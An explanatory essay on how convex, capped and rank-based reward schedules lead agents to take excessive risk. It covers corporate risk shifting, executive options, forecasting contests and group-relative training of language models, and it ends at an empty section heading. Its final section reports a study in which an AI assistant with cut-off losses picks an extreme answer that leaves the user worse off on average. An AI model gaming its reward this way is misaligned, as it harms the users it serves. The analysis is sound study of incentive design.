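# How convex and rank-based rewards push learning agents and forecasters toward excessive risk

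## What makes a reward schedule favour risk

A reward schedule is a rule that turns measured performance into reward. Examples include a company's bonus plan, the prize list of a forecasting contest, and the formula that scores a language model's answers during training. Economists call the party that wants the result and sets the reward the principal, and the person or system that acts and collects the reward the agent. Some schedules add more reward for extra success than they remove for extra failure. The agent then gains from making its results more variable, sometimes even when doing so lowers the average result. This effect appears in the theory of corporate debt, in contests between forecasters, and more recently in work on how developers train and rank language models.

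Suppose an agent can choose between a certain result of 5 and a coin flip between 0 and 8. The coin flip averages 4, so a principal who cares about the average prefers the certain 5. Whether the agent also prefers it depends on the reward rule.

| Rule | Reward for the sure 5 | Average reward for the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point | 5 | 4 |
| A bonus of 1 for any result above 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
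| One unit per point, with a cap at 6 | 5 | 3 |

Only the bonus makes the coin flip attractive, although it is the worse option. Under the cap, the coin flip looks even worse than it is, because an 8 earns no more than a 6.

### Curvature and spread

Behind the table stands Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. A reward schedule is convex if each further unit of performance adds at least as much reward as the one before, so that its graph runs straight or bends upward. The inequality says that the average reward over a spread of results is then at least as large as the reward for the average result. With r for the schedule, X for the uncertain result and E for the average:

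E[r(X)] ≥ r(E[X])

For a concave schedule, whose graph bends downward, the sign turns round. For a straight line the two sides are equal.

Suppose the reward is the square of the result. The sure 5 earns 25. The coin flip between 0 and 8 earns 0 or 64, so its average reward is 32, even though its average result is only 4. A sure 4 would earn 16. Lowering the average result from 5 to 4 therefore reduces the reward by 9, and the spread adds 16.

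*Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) applies Jensen's inequality, named after a different Jensen, to managers' pay. It describes a manager who can meet the budget every year for a bonus of $12,000, or can shift business between years so that performance alternates between 80% and 120% of budget. On a convex plan, the bad year pays $10,000 and the good year $20,000, an average of $15,000. The manager therefore has a reason to create the swings even if they somewhat reduce the firm's performance in both years. Jensen adds that Chrysler put its dealers on such a plan in January 2001, and blames it for an 18% fall in sales that April. One month's sales are weak evidence that the plan caused the fall, but the bonus calculation holds either way.

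A mean-preserving spread makes results more variable while leaving their average the same. The coin flip between 0 and 8, for example, is a mean-preserving spread of a sure 4. Economists use such spreads to separate the effect of variability from that of a change in the average. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, constructed them by moving probability from the middle of a distribution to its two tails while keeping the mean fixed. They proved that a series of these shifts is equivalent to adding noise that averages zero whatever the original result was, and also to a change that every risk-averse person dislikes.

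Higher variance (a larger average squared distance from the mean) is a looser condition than a mean-preserving spread, and it can mislead. For example, one gamble yields 6 with probability 5/6 and 0 otherwise, while another yields 3 with probability 3/4 and 11 otherwise. Both have a mean of 5, but the first has a variance of 5 and the second a variance of 12. A schedule that pays one unit per point up to a cap of 3 pays an average of 2.5 for the first gamble and 3 for the second, which never yields less than 3. This schedule is concave, and no concave schedule favours a mean-preserving spread, so the second gamble is not a mean-preserving spread of the first.

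Whether a schedule favours risk depends on its curvature over the results the agent can reach. A threshold bonus is convex for an agent below the threshold, who can only gain the bonus, and concave for an agent above it, who can only lose it. Suppose the bonus is paid for results above 6. An agent holding a sure 5 raises its expected reward by taking a fair flip between 2 and 8, because its chance of the bonus goes from zero to one half. An agent holding a sure 7 loses from a fair flip between 4 and 10, which turns a certain bonus into an even chance. An agent at 5 who can move the result by only half a point either way gains nothing from gambling, because it cannot reach the threshold. For smooth schedules in general, Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that if a schedule is neither convex nor concave across a range, some spreads within that range raise the expected reward and others lower it.

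The typical executive bonus, as Jensen describes it, has both a convex and a concave bend. It pays nothing until performance reaches about 80% of target, where it jumps, and then rises with performance up to a cap near 120%. Managers who are sure to miss the 80% threshold move future expenses into the current year, since missing by more doesn't reduce their bonus. Those close to the cap hold results back for next year. Jensen proposes a bonus that changes linearly with performance throughout, with no threshold or cap. He concedes that managers would still have a reason to overstate performance, which only good controls and penalties can address.

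Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, worked out how much an agent can extract when gambling is free. In their model the agent first exerts effort, then privately sees an intermediate result x, and can then add any noise that averages zero before the principal sees the final result and pays. The agent gambles wherever the schedule is convex at x, and ends up with the best average that any fair gamble around x can deliver. If v(y) is what the agent gets from a final result y, that best average is

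vᶜ(x) = the highest value of (1 − p)·v(w) + p·v(z), over all w, z and p with (1 − p)·w + p·z = x

The function vᶜ is the concave closure of v, which is the graph of v with every dip replaced by a straight line across it. For the threshold bonus, with 0 as the worst possible result, that line runs from 0 up to the threshold at 6. An agent with a result of 5 can therefore gamble between 0 and slightly over 6, collecting the bonus almost five times in six and leaving the principal with nothing the rest of the time.

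Free gambling therefore removes any convexity the principal puts into the pay schedule. Barron and colleagues show that if neither party likes risk, the principal does at least as well by offering a schedule with no convex stretch. If the agent is indifferent to risk and his pay cannot fall below a set minimum, a linear schedule maximises the principal's profit. Without the threat of gambling, the principal would prefer convex pay, because concentrating money on the highest results is a cheap way to motivate effort. When gambling costs the agent something, the principal keeps some of that advantage by offering a schedule that is convex, but not convex enough to make gambling worthwhile.

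### The agent's taste for risk and the principal's loss

An agent's own attitude to risk can offset the schedule's effect or add to it, because its choices depend on how much it values the pay for each result. If a schedule pays the square of the result and the agent values money by its square root, the value it places on the pay is proportional to the result, so it takes the sure 5 over the coin flip.

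Risk aversion does not prevent excessive risk-taking under a threshold bonus. The schedule has only two levels of pay, so anyone who prefers more money to less wants the larger chance of the higher level. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) rely on the same fact for contests with one prize, where every entrant wants the highest possible probability of winning, however cautious they are with money.

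A risk is excessive when it raises the agent's expected reward but lowers the expected result for the principal, the party the agent works for. Under the bonus, the flip between 0 and 8 is excessive because it raises the agent's reward from 0 to 0.5 while lowering the principal's result from 5 to 4. The flip between 2 and 8 is not excessive if the principal cares only about the average, since the average stays at 5 and the principal loses only the bonus. Caps can make an agent refuse gambles that would benefit the principal. If the agent can choose between a sure 5 and a flip between 2 and 12, a cap at 6 makes the flip worth only 4 to the agent, who will turn it down even though it is worth 7 to the principal. A principal who caps rewards to stop bad gambles will therefore lose some good ones too.

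Some principals want variance. In a search for a drug candidate or a mathematical proof, only the best find gets used, and failures do little harm beyond the wasted effort. Suppose the principal commissions two attempts and keeps the better result. Two sure 5s give a 5. Two independent coin flips, each yielding 8 or 0, give an 8 three times in four, so they average 6, and ten flips average 7.99. If all ten attempts depend on the same flip, the average is 4 again. With independent attempts, then, the coin flip is worse than the sure 5 for a single attempt but better for two or more, and a bonus for high results steers the agent toward the option that is better for the principal. Developers can also train a model directly on the best of k attempts, an objective called max@k.

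A principal may also want variance because someone else pays for the failures. Barron and colleagues cite the argument that bank shareholders had reason to encourage risk before the 2008 crisis because they expected a government rescue. A gamble that suits shareholders can still be ruinous for taxpayers or lenders, so whether a risk is excessive depends on whose result is being considered. Economists use the term "asset substitution" when a firm's owners gain from a riskier project because lenders bear much of the downside.

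### Training, ranking and scoring

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more probable. A language model is itself the policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible answers to a prompt. Training samples some answers, scores them with a reward function, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the goal as maximising the expected value of the reward R(y, y\*), where y is the sampled answer and y\* the correct one. For models that reason step by step, the standard R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

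A learner that maximises expected reward has no aversion to risk that could offset a convex schedule, unless the designer writes one into the reward. A human manager on a convex bonus plan may still hold back for fear of a bad year.

Many developers use group-relative training (GRPO, for group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeek-Math model. The procedure samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each against the others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the rating, called the advantage, of answer i with reward Rᵢ as

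Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In group-relative training, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives larger advantages on prompts where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out this bias. Subtracting the mean shifts every answer's reward in the group by the same amount, so the differences between rewards stay the same. Although the method compares answers, it doesn't give a separate reward for ranking first.

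A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and a leaderboard ranks systems or people by their scores on it. The score may be a simple average, but the reward that matters to the entrant (money, a job offer, publicity) depends on rank. Witkowski and colleagues mention Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions and ranks entries by how well they predict data the entrants have not seen. Recruiters use the rankings to hire the top developers. Prizes for rank add a second reward schedule to the scoring method, which can be steeply convex for an entrant in the middle of the field.

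The same layering matters for forecasts, where the first schedule is often well designed. A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. The most familiar example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), where lower scores are better.

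Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a probability p of 0.7 and states a probability q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at q = p. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. Stating either 0.5 or 0.9 raises it to 0.25, and stating certainty raises it to 0.30. This result depends on the squaring. If the score were the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the forecaster would minimise it by claiming that rain is certain.

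The convexity of a strictly proper scoring rule is useful because it rewards knowledge. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 expects a Brier score of 0.25. If research will move the belief to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chances, the expected score improves to 0.16. The two possible beliefs are a mean-preserving spread of the original belief, and the spread reflects information gained from the research. A forecaster who skips the research and states 0.8 anyway expects a worse score of 0.34.

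Honest reporting remains the best strategy only if the payment is a linear function of the score. Suppose the organiser of the rain forecast pays a fixed prize for any Brier score below 0.05. The honest report of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not, so it never wins. A report of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it rains, so it wins with a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.9 therefore raises the forecaster's expected reward while lowering the forecast's expected accuracy, which is excessive risk in the sense defined above, even though the underlying scoring rule is strictly proper.

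## Risk shifting in firms whose owners have limited liability

When a company borrows money, its owners have a convex reward schedule. Lenders collect first, up to the amount owed, and the owners keep whatever remains. If the firm cannot repay, the owners lose their shares but do not have to cover the shortfall. This limit on their losses is called limited liability.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, examine how the floor on losses affects an owner's choice of projects. They compare the owner of a heavily indebted firm to a poker player who has borrowed at a fixed interest rate and can lose only a very small stake of his own. A long shot suits such a player because he keeps most of the winnings if he wins, and the lender bears most of the loss if he doesn't. When a firm's owner takes on riskier projects at the lender's expense in this way, economists call it asset substitution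 or risk shifting.

### Equity as a call option

Suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose between two projects that cost the same. The safe project pays 110. The risky one pays 160 or 20 with equal probability. Interest and taxes are zero, and everyone cares only about average payoffs.

| | Safe project | Risky project succeeds | Risky project fails | Risky project on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
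| Firm value | 110 | 160 | 20 | 90 |
| Owners receive | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Lenders receive | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

The owners prefer the risky project, which triples their average payoff while lowering the value of the firm by 20. The lenders lose 40, half of which goes to the owners while the other half disappears. Jensen and Meckling write the owners' gain as

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

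Here S is the value of the owners' shares, B the value of the debt and V the value of the whole firm, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the risky one. In the example, the lenders lose 40 and the firm as a whole loses 20, so the owners gain 40 − 20 = 20. Owners gain from a project that lowers the firm's value whenever it lowers the value of the debt by more.

With firm value V and debt D, the owners receive max(V − D, 0). This payoff is zero until V reaches D and then rises one for one with V, like the payoff of a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price. The owners can in effect buy the firm back from the lenders for D when the debt falls due, and will do so only if it is worth more than D. Jensen and Meckling (1976) took this view from the option-pricing theory that Black and Scholes published in 1973. Galai and Masulis (1976), in *The option pricing model and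 the risk factor of stock*, combined option pricing with the standard model of how markets price risk, and showed how unexpected changes in a firm's assets can affect its shares and its debt differently. A call option gains value as the underlying asset becomes more volatile, because its holder benefits from good outcomes and can decline to buy after bad ones. Any rule that cuts off losses makes volatility more valuable in the same way, including one that clips an AI agent's negative rewards.

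Owners don't care how far below the floor a failure falls. If the risky project paid 60 on failure instead of 20, it would be a fair gamble with an average payoff of 110. The owners would still average 30, while the lenders would average 80. The drop from 60 to 20 costs the owners nothing, so they may accept not only mean-preserving spreads but also projects that lower the firm's value.

The owners' incentive to take risk depends on how much the firm owes. For any debt D between 20 and 110, the owners get 110 − D from the safe project and an average of (160 − D)/2 from the risky one, so they prefer the risky one only if the debt exceeds 60. An owner with enough of her own money at stake chooses the same project she would with no debt. Jensen and Meckling use this to explain why nobody lends $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur has invested $10,000.

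Lenders would take too little risk if they made the choice, because their payoff, the smaller of V and D, is capped. They would reject a project that pays 200 or 60 with equal chance, since they would receive 80 on average instead of a safe 100, even though the project would raise the firm's average value to 130. Jensen and Meckling recognised that lenders with enough control could force a firm to take too little risk and lower its total value.

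They also warned that the Black–Scholes formula does not strictly apply here, because it assumes that the firm's total value is independent of its debt, which is no longer true once debt changes the choice of project. But the owners' preference for risk follows from the shape of their payoff, and the formula is needed only to price the shares.

### Who bears the cost

The owner in the example profits only if the lenders expected the safe project. Lenders who foresee the switch will pay just 60 for a promise of 100. The owner then has 60 in cash and shares worth 30, a total of 90. She would have 110 if she could commit to the safe project, so she bears the whole loss of 20. She could have raised almost as much cash by promising slightly less than 60, because she would then have no reason to gamble and the lenders could count on full repayment.

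An owner in this position will pay to restrict her own choices. Jensen and Meckling distinguish bonding costs, which the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour, from monitoring costs, which arise when the other side checks on the agent. Suppose a guarantee of the safe project would cost the firm 8, while a covenant (a condition in the loan contract) would let lenders enforce the same choice at a cost of 5. The owner gets 90 if she does neither, 102 with the guarantee and 105 with the covenant. She will offer the covenant voluntarily, because the lenders pass their monitoring costs on to her by paying less for the debt.

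Lenders use covenants to limit dividends or further borrowing, for example. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could ever rule out risk shifting, because they would have to cover most of what the firm does, including the riskiness of each project. Such broad covenants would also sometimes block good decisions, and lenders who wanted complete protection would end up running the firm.

Fama and Miller (1972) gave a similar numerical example but considered conflicts between shareholders and creditors probably unimportant in practice, since most investments that raise a firm's value help both groups. Jensen and Meckling replied that the size of the conflict was an empirical question.

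### Future profits and the cost of the next loan

The firm in Jensen and Meckling's model undertakes one project and then closes. Owners who expect to stay in business have more to lose, because limited liability does not protect them against the loss of future profits. *Leverage and Growth Opportunities*, by Brito and John, adds such profits, G, which the owners can earn only if they keep control of the firm.

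In the example above, the owners now get 10 + G from the safe project and an average of (60 + G)/2 from the risky one. If G, their future profits, exceeds 40, they choose the safe project. If G is much larger, they become too cautious. For example, if G is 120 and the risky project's chance of success rises to 70%, its average payoff rises to 118. The firm as a whole would now do better with the risky project, but the owners still choose the safe one because it gives them 130, while the risky one gives them an average of 0.7 × 180 = 126. In Brito and John's model, the owners take too little risk whenever the future profits they would lose in bankruptcy exceed the debt they would escape, which is 80 in this example.

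Brito and John think this explains why firms often sell assets and concentrate on their main business after a leveraged buyout. Economists had already made a similar argument about banks. Government deposit insurance gives a bank's owners a reason to gamble, but the risk of losing a valuable banking licence if the bank fails discourages them. This deterrent weakens when competition or regulation makes the licence worth less.

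Even without profitable projects ahead, a firm may avoid risk in order to keep borrowing cheaply. Berg and Heider (2024), in *Leverage and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, describe a firm with assets of 100 and debt of 70 that must take out a new loan after one period. In each of two periods, the owner can do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of gaining or losing 20. Bankruptcy would cost the lenders 10. If she gambles first and wins, the firm is worth 120 and her share is 50. If she loses, the firm is worth 80 and still owes 70, so gambling again would be worth 15 to her and doing nothing only 10. The new lenders foresee this and demand a repayment of 90. They will collect 90 half the time and 50 after bankruptcy costs the other half, which averages to the 70 they lend. Her share is then worth 5 on average. The first gamble is therefore worth an average of 27.5 to her, less than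 the 30 she has by doing nothing.

In this model, firms with moderate debt avoid risk. Firms with heavy debt take risks because they have already lost access to cheap loans, and firms with little debt are indifferent. Moderately indebted firms have only a weak reason to avoid risk if bankruptcy costs little. The gap of 2.5 in the example is a quarter of the assumed bankruptcy cost. Jensen and Meckling cite an estimate by Warner (1977), based on 11 railroad bankruptcies, that the cost averaged 2.5% of the firm's value three years before bankruptcy. At that rate, bankruptcy would cost a firm worth 80 only 2, and the gap would shrink to 0.5, which a risky project with a slightly higher average payoff would outweigh. The model also relies on short-term loans, since an owner with long-term debt doesn't need a new loan after a bad first period.

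### Risk-averse managers with options

In large companies, managers choose the projects, and much of a manager's wealth and career may depend on that one firm. Boards often pay managers partly in stock options, which let them buy shares later at a fixed price. In 2000, options made up 49% of the total pay of S&P 500 chief executives (Shue and Townsend, 2013, *Swinging for the Fences*). Like the shares of an indebted firm, an option gains market value with volatility. But it also makes the manager's wealth more sensitive to the share price, and a risk-averse manager may respond by making the firm safer. Ross (2004) called this the magnification effect.

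A hypothetical manager has 100 in savings and options to buy shares, currently worth 110, at 100 each. The manager's utility is the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same utility. A risky strategy would move the share price to 80 or 140 with equal probability.

With 10 options, the safe strategy gives the manager a total wealth of 200. The risky strategy gives 100 or 500, which this manager values as much as a certain 224 (the square root of 100 × 500), so the manager takes the risk. With 50 options, the safe strategy gives 600. The risky strategy gives 100 or 2,100, which the manager values as much as a certain 458, so the manager declines the risk. The manager's choice switches at 20 options. Each option has the same convex payoff whatever the size of the grant, but a larger grant puts more of the manager's wealth at risk.

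In *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, Carpenter (2000) worked out how much risk a risk-averse manager takes when she is paid in options and can keep adjusting the risk of the assets as their value changes. If the assets have lost almost all their value, she chooses extreme volatility because she has little left to lose. Otherwise, she sometimes chooses less volatility than she would when investing her own money, and giving her more options makes her reduce it.

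Shareholders may want a firm to take more risk, because they can spread their money across many firms while its chief executive cannot. A summary in the Review of Finance, *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, describes a model in which chief executives take too little risk when they aren't rewarded enough for it. An option grant that increases volatility may therefore correct a manager's excessive caution, and showing that the risk was excessive requires evidence that average results suffered.

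### What firms do when they owe too much

Eisdorfer (2008) used 40 years of data on financially distressed firms to test for risk shifting. Uncertainty normally gives a firm reason to postpone an investment it cannot reverse, but the study found that distressed firms invested more when volatility was high, and that these investments created less value. Both findings are consistent with owners gambling with lenders' money.

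*Empirical Evidence on Corporate Risk‐Shifting* compares the operating risk of non-financial firms before and after they issue debt, because new debt gives owners a new opportunity to shift risk. Risk rose significantly, even after adjusting for industry-wide changes. The rise was larger for firms with low credit ratings and for those that did not issue debt again. The latter result is consistent with the idea that the need for future loans restrains owners. However, a firm may borrow because it already plans a riskier expansion, so the timing alone does not show that debt caused the change.

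Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that oil and gas companies closer to financial distress reduced their investment risk, which is the opposite of risk shifting. The study used changes in debt burdens that the companies had not chosen. Their investments fall into two fairly clear classes, exploratory wells and development wells. Exploratory wells fail nearly six times as often, so a company that wants to take more risk can drill more of them. The reduction in risk was most common among companies with short-term debt, bank loans or tight loan covenants.

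This is better evidence on cause and effect than a comparison of firms before and after borrowing, although it comes from a single industry. Gilje interprets the result as a sign that lenders' contracts hold owners back, so the owners may still have wanted to gamble. Debt can also distort investment without making it riskier. Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy (2020), in *Drilling and Debt*, studied 69 oil and gas firms and found that the heavily indebted ones completed projects early, which reduced long-run returns. These firms did this especially before renegotiating their debts, apparently to have more collateral to show lenders.

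Berg and Heider surveyed the empirical papers and found that a third reported more risk-taking at higher debt, a third less, and a third a U-shaped relationship. Their own data from 2010 to 2019, which cover listed American firms and both listed and private European firms, also form a U. Firms with medium debt had about half the risk of firms with the lowest or highest debt, measured by how much their return on assets varied. The pattern matches their model at medium and high debt, but it is a correlation. Firms in volatile businesses may keep debt low for safety, which would produce the higher risk at low debt without any change in the owners' behaviour.

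### What executives do when they receive more options

Comparing firms that grant many options with firms that grant few can mislead about whether options cause risk-taking. A fast-growing company may have volatile projects and pay in options for unrelated reasons, and an overconfident executive may like both volatile projects and option pay. *Yesterdays Heroes*, a paper on pay in financial firms, adds that pay and risk can be correlated even when managers have no control over risk and investors set pay sensibly.

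Shue and Townsend got around this problem by using the way many corporate boards schedule option grants. These boards keep the total value of an executive's yearly grant the same for a cycle of two to five years, then raise it when a new cycle begins. The increase depends more on the calendar than on the firm's current plans. Because a board might end a cycle early for business reasons, Shue and Townsend predicted the start of each new cycle from the length of earlier ones. For example, an executive whose cycles began in 1990 and 1992 should start new ones in 1994 and 1996.

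They also compared these executives with others who receive a fixed number of options each year. When the whole stock market rises, each new option is worth more, so executives on fixed-number plans, unlike those on fixed-value plans, receive a more valuable grant through no action of their own.

The published version of *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (Shue and Townsend, 2017) reports that a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the firm's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. So for grants of the usual size, the convex payoff increased risk-taking more than the executives' caution reduced it. This doesn't contradict Carpenter's result, since much larger grants could still have the opposite effect.

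Executives responded to the options mainly by borrowing more rather than by replacing safe projects with risky ones, and most of the increase came from this borrowing. Debt makes shares more volatile even if the firm's operations stay the same. For example, a 10% fall in the value of the assets costs shareholders 12.5% when debt finances a fifth of the firm, and 20% when it finances half. The 2013 version found little effect on shareholders' later returns, with a slight tendency toward lower ones, which is weak evidence that the added risk was excessive.

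Other researchers used changes in accounting rules that made options less attractive to companies. Shue and Townsend report that Chava and Purnanandam (2010) found that options increase risk-taking, while Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) found no effect. The effect of the rules is hard to isolate because they changed for all firms at once, when boards were already turning to other forms of pay that resemble options. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, which studies one of these rule changes, also describes the earlier evidence as mixed. It cites Low (2009), who found that after firms gained more protection from takeovers, chief executives reduced risk if their pay gave them little reward for volatility.

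### Convertible debt

Lenders can also discourage owners from taking excessive risks by claiming part of the gains. Convertible debt does this by letting lenders exchange their loan for shares. Green (1984) showed that, in a one-period model, a suitable convertible loan removes the owners' incentive to increase risk.

Suppose the lenders in the running example can exchange their claim of 100 for 90% of the firm. If the owners choose the safe project, 90% of 110 is 99, so the lenders take repayment and the owners keep 10. If the risky project succeeds, the lenders convert and receive 144, which leaves the owners 16. The owners now average 8 from the risky project, so they prefer the safe one. At firm values high enough for the lenders to convert, the owners keep only 10% of any further gain instead of all of it.

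The terms must suit the firm's situation when the gamble becomes available. If business worsens after the loan and both projects pay 20 less, the safe project yields 90, all of which goes to the lenders. The risky project still leaves the owners with 14 if it succeeds, or 7 on average, so they gamble after all.

François, Hübner and Papageorgiou (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of Risk-Shifting Incentives with Convertible Debt*, studied risk shifting in a firm that has both convertible debt and ordinary debt that ranks ahead of it. They found that risk shifting remains possible even if the parties choose the original terms to make it as unlikely as they can. In a sample they cite, convertible bonds issued between 1983 and 1998 had a median life of about 20 years, long enough for a firm's circumstances to change.

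Convertible lenders may even join shareholders in favoring more risk. If they convert early, they become shareholders in a firm with only shares and ordinary debt, where all shareholders gain from more risk. They would normally do better to wait, because converting gives up the choice between repayment and shares. In the model of François and colleagues, they sometimes convert early anyway, because what they gain at the ordinary lenders' expense is worth more to them than the right to wait.

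### Floors, ceilings and delayed bonuses

In the running example, a manager who receives 1% of the whole firm's value gets 1.10 from the safe project and an average of 0.90 from the risky one. A manager who receives 10% of the shares gets 1 from the safe project and an average of 3 from the risky one. Both contracts are linear, but the second gives the manager the same incentive to gamble as the owners. Tying pay to the whole firm's value would protect lenders, but shareholders appoint the board that sets pay, and they gain by changing the contract once the firm has borrowed the money.

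Subramanian (2003), in *Carrots or Sticks?*, assumes that nobody can renegotiate the manager's contract and asks which contract would be best for the firm as a whole. The manager is indifferent to risk and can switch at any time between a low-volatility strategy and a high-volatility one. The market prices both fairly, so switching itself destroys no value. The firm does best with the high-volatility strategy when cash flow is low and the low-volatility strategy when it is high.

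If the volatile strategy has the higher average return, the contract pays the manager a share of cash flow up to a ceiling. Well below the ceiling, the manager chooses the volatile strategy for its higher return. Above it, the manager chooses the safer strategy because the bonus can only fall. If the volatile strategy has the lower average return, the manager needs a floor on pay to be willing to use it in bad times. If the average returns are equal, the contract has both a floor and a ceiling. These results hold only if the strategies differ much more in volatility than in average return.

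Subramanian suggests that this could explain why many bonus plans have floors and ceilings, which Jensen wanted to abolish. The two recommendations rest on different assumptions. In Subramanian's model, a floor encourages volatility that the firm wants, but in the running example it would encourage the manager to take a project that destroys value.

Employers can also delay a bonus, or reserve the right to take it back if later results are bad (a clawback), to catch strategies that earn steady profits for years before a large loss. Barron and colleagues mention a suggested example, the insurer American International Group, where poorly designed incentives may have encouraged risking rare but enormous losses in return for earnings that looked stable.

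Suppose a trader receives 10% of each year's profit and no bonus in a year with a loss. A safe strategy earns 5 a year for five years and pays the trader 2.5 in total. A risky one earns 20 a year for four years, and in the fifth year either earns another 20 or loses 200 with equal chance. Over the five years, the risky strategy loses the employer a total of 10 on average before bonuses, but pays the trader an average total of 9.

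If the employer holds all bonuses until the end and pays 10% of the total profit, the trader gets 10 when the last year goes well and nothing when it goes badly. The average bonus falls from 9 to 5, which is still twice the reward for playing safe. A clawback of all five years' bonuses has the same effect. Under either scheme, the trader can lose no more than the bonuses, so the total bonus cannot fall below zero. Removing the incentive entirely would require the trader to bear a share of the losses, for example by putting up money at the start, but few employees could afford to cover 10% of a very large loss.

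### Why free gambling leads to linear pay

Unlike the trader, who had only one gamble available, the agent in Barron and colleagues' model (*Theoretical Economics*, 2020) can take any fair gamble after seeing his intermediate result. A small example shows why linear pay is then best if the agent is risk-neutral and guaranteed a minimum payment.

Suppose the possible results are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's pay cannot be less than 0. If he makes an effort, these results have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If he does not, 0 and 5 are equally likely and 10 never occurs. His reward for effort is his average pay when he makes an effort minus his average pay when he does not.

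| Pay for 0, 5 and 10 | Average pay with effort | Average pay without effort | Reward for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex: 0, 0, 12, no gambling possible | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Convex: 0, 0, 12, free gambling | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Linear: 0, 3, 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capped: 0, 4, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the agent can't gamble, paying him only for a result of 10 gives the strongest motivation for the money, because a 10 is the clearest sign of effort. Suppose a 10 pays 12. An agent who can gamble and sees a 5 will turn it into an even chance of 0 or 10, which pays him 6 on average. His average pay is then the same as under a linear contract that pays 0, 6 and 12 for results of 0, 5 and 10. Gambling doubles the principal's wage bill without changing the reward for effort, so she would do just as well to offer the linear contract.

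The capped contract also prevents gambling and costs the principal the same as the linear contract of 0, 3, 6, but it pays too much of that money for a middling result that the agent often reaches without effort. Moving pay from middling results to high ones motivates him more, until the schedule becomes a straight line. Moving more would make the schedule convex, and he would gamble again. Barron and colleagues prove that the linear contract remains optimal whatever the principal's attitude to risk, and is the only optimal contract if she dislikes risk.

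This protection weakens the agent's incentive to work. If gambling had been impossible, the convex contract would have given twice the reward for effort at the same average wage of 3. If the agent is risk-averse, the principal may prefer a concave contract to a linear one, so that the agent's pay varies less with luck at high results.

The argument also applies to a salesperson who can choose when to record a sale. Under a convex commission, bunching sales into one period pays more than spreading them out, just as a gamble pays more on average than a guaranteed middling result. Barron and colleagues show that the two problems are mathematically equivalent and that linear pay solves both.

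## Learning agents whose losses are cut off

An AI agent can have limited liability even though it owns nothing. If it must stop when its budget runs out, any loss beyond that budget falls on whoever deployed it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investment agent whose rewards end at bankruptcy, while the human it works for may still owe the debts.

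A survival bandit can model a learning agent whose losses are cut off. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, such as slot machines. In a survival bandit, each reward also changes the agent's budget, and play ends when the budget reaches zero.

### The survival bandit

Suppose an agent has a budget of b and its next action brings a reward R, which may be negative. A loss larger than b reduces the agent's total by only b, so the action adds the larger of −b and R. The designer asked the agent only to maximize total reward and specified no attitude to risk. The limit on losses comes entirely from the rule that ends play when the budget runs out, and it gives the agent the same payoff shape as the owners of an indebted firm.

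The value of following a given policy from round t onward is

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b)·v_{t+1}(b′)

where the sum runs over all budgets b′ above zero that the agent might have in the next round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the first part limited liability and the second part survival. The limited-liability term favours risk, as it does for a firm's owners. The survival term favours caution, because an agent that goes broke earns nothing in later rounds.

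The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. Each answer adds to or subtracts from this budget, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. A satisfied reaction adds 10 and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied reaction subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant has a budget of 10 and expects one more round.

| Answer | Possible rewards | True average | Average with losses cut off at 10 |
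|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate, fairly shallow | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, deeply detailed | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The floor turns both the −20 and the −100 into −10. The moderate and extreme answers then differ only in that the extreme one fails half as often, so the assistant chooses it. On average, this leaves the user 2.5 worse off than the moderate answer would.

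### How budget and horizon change the choice

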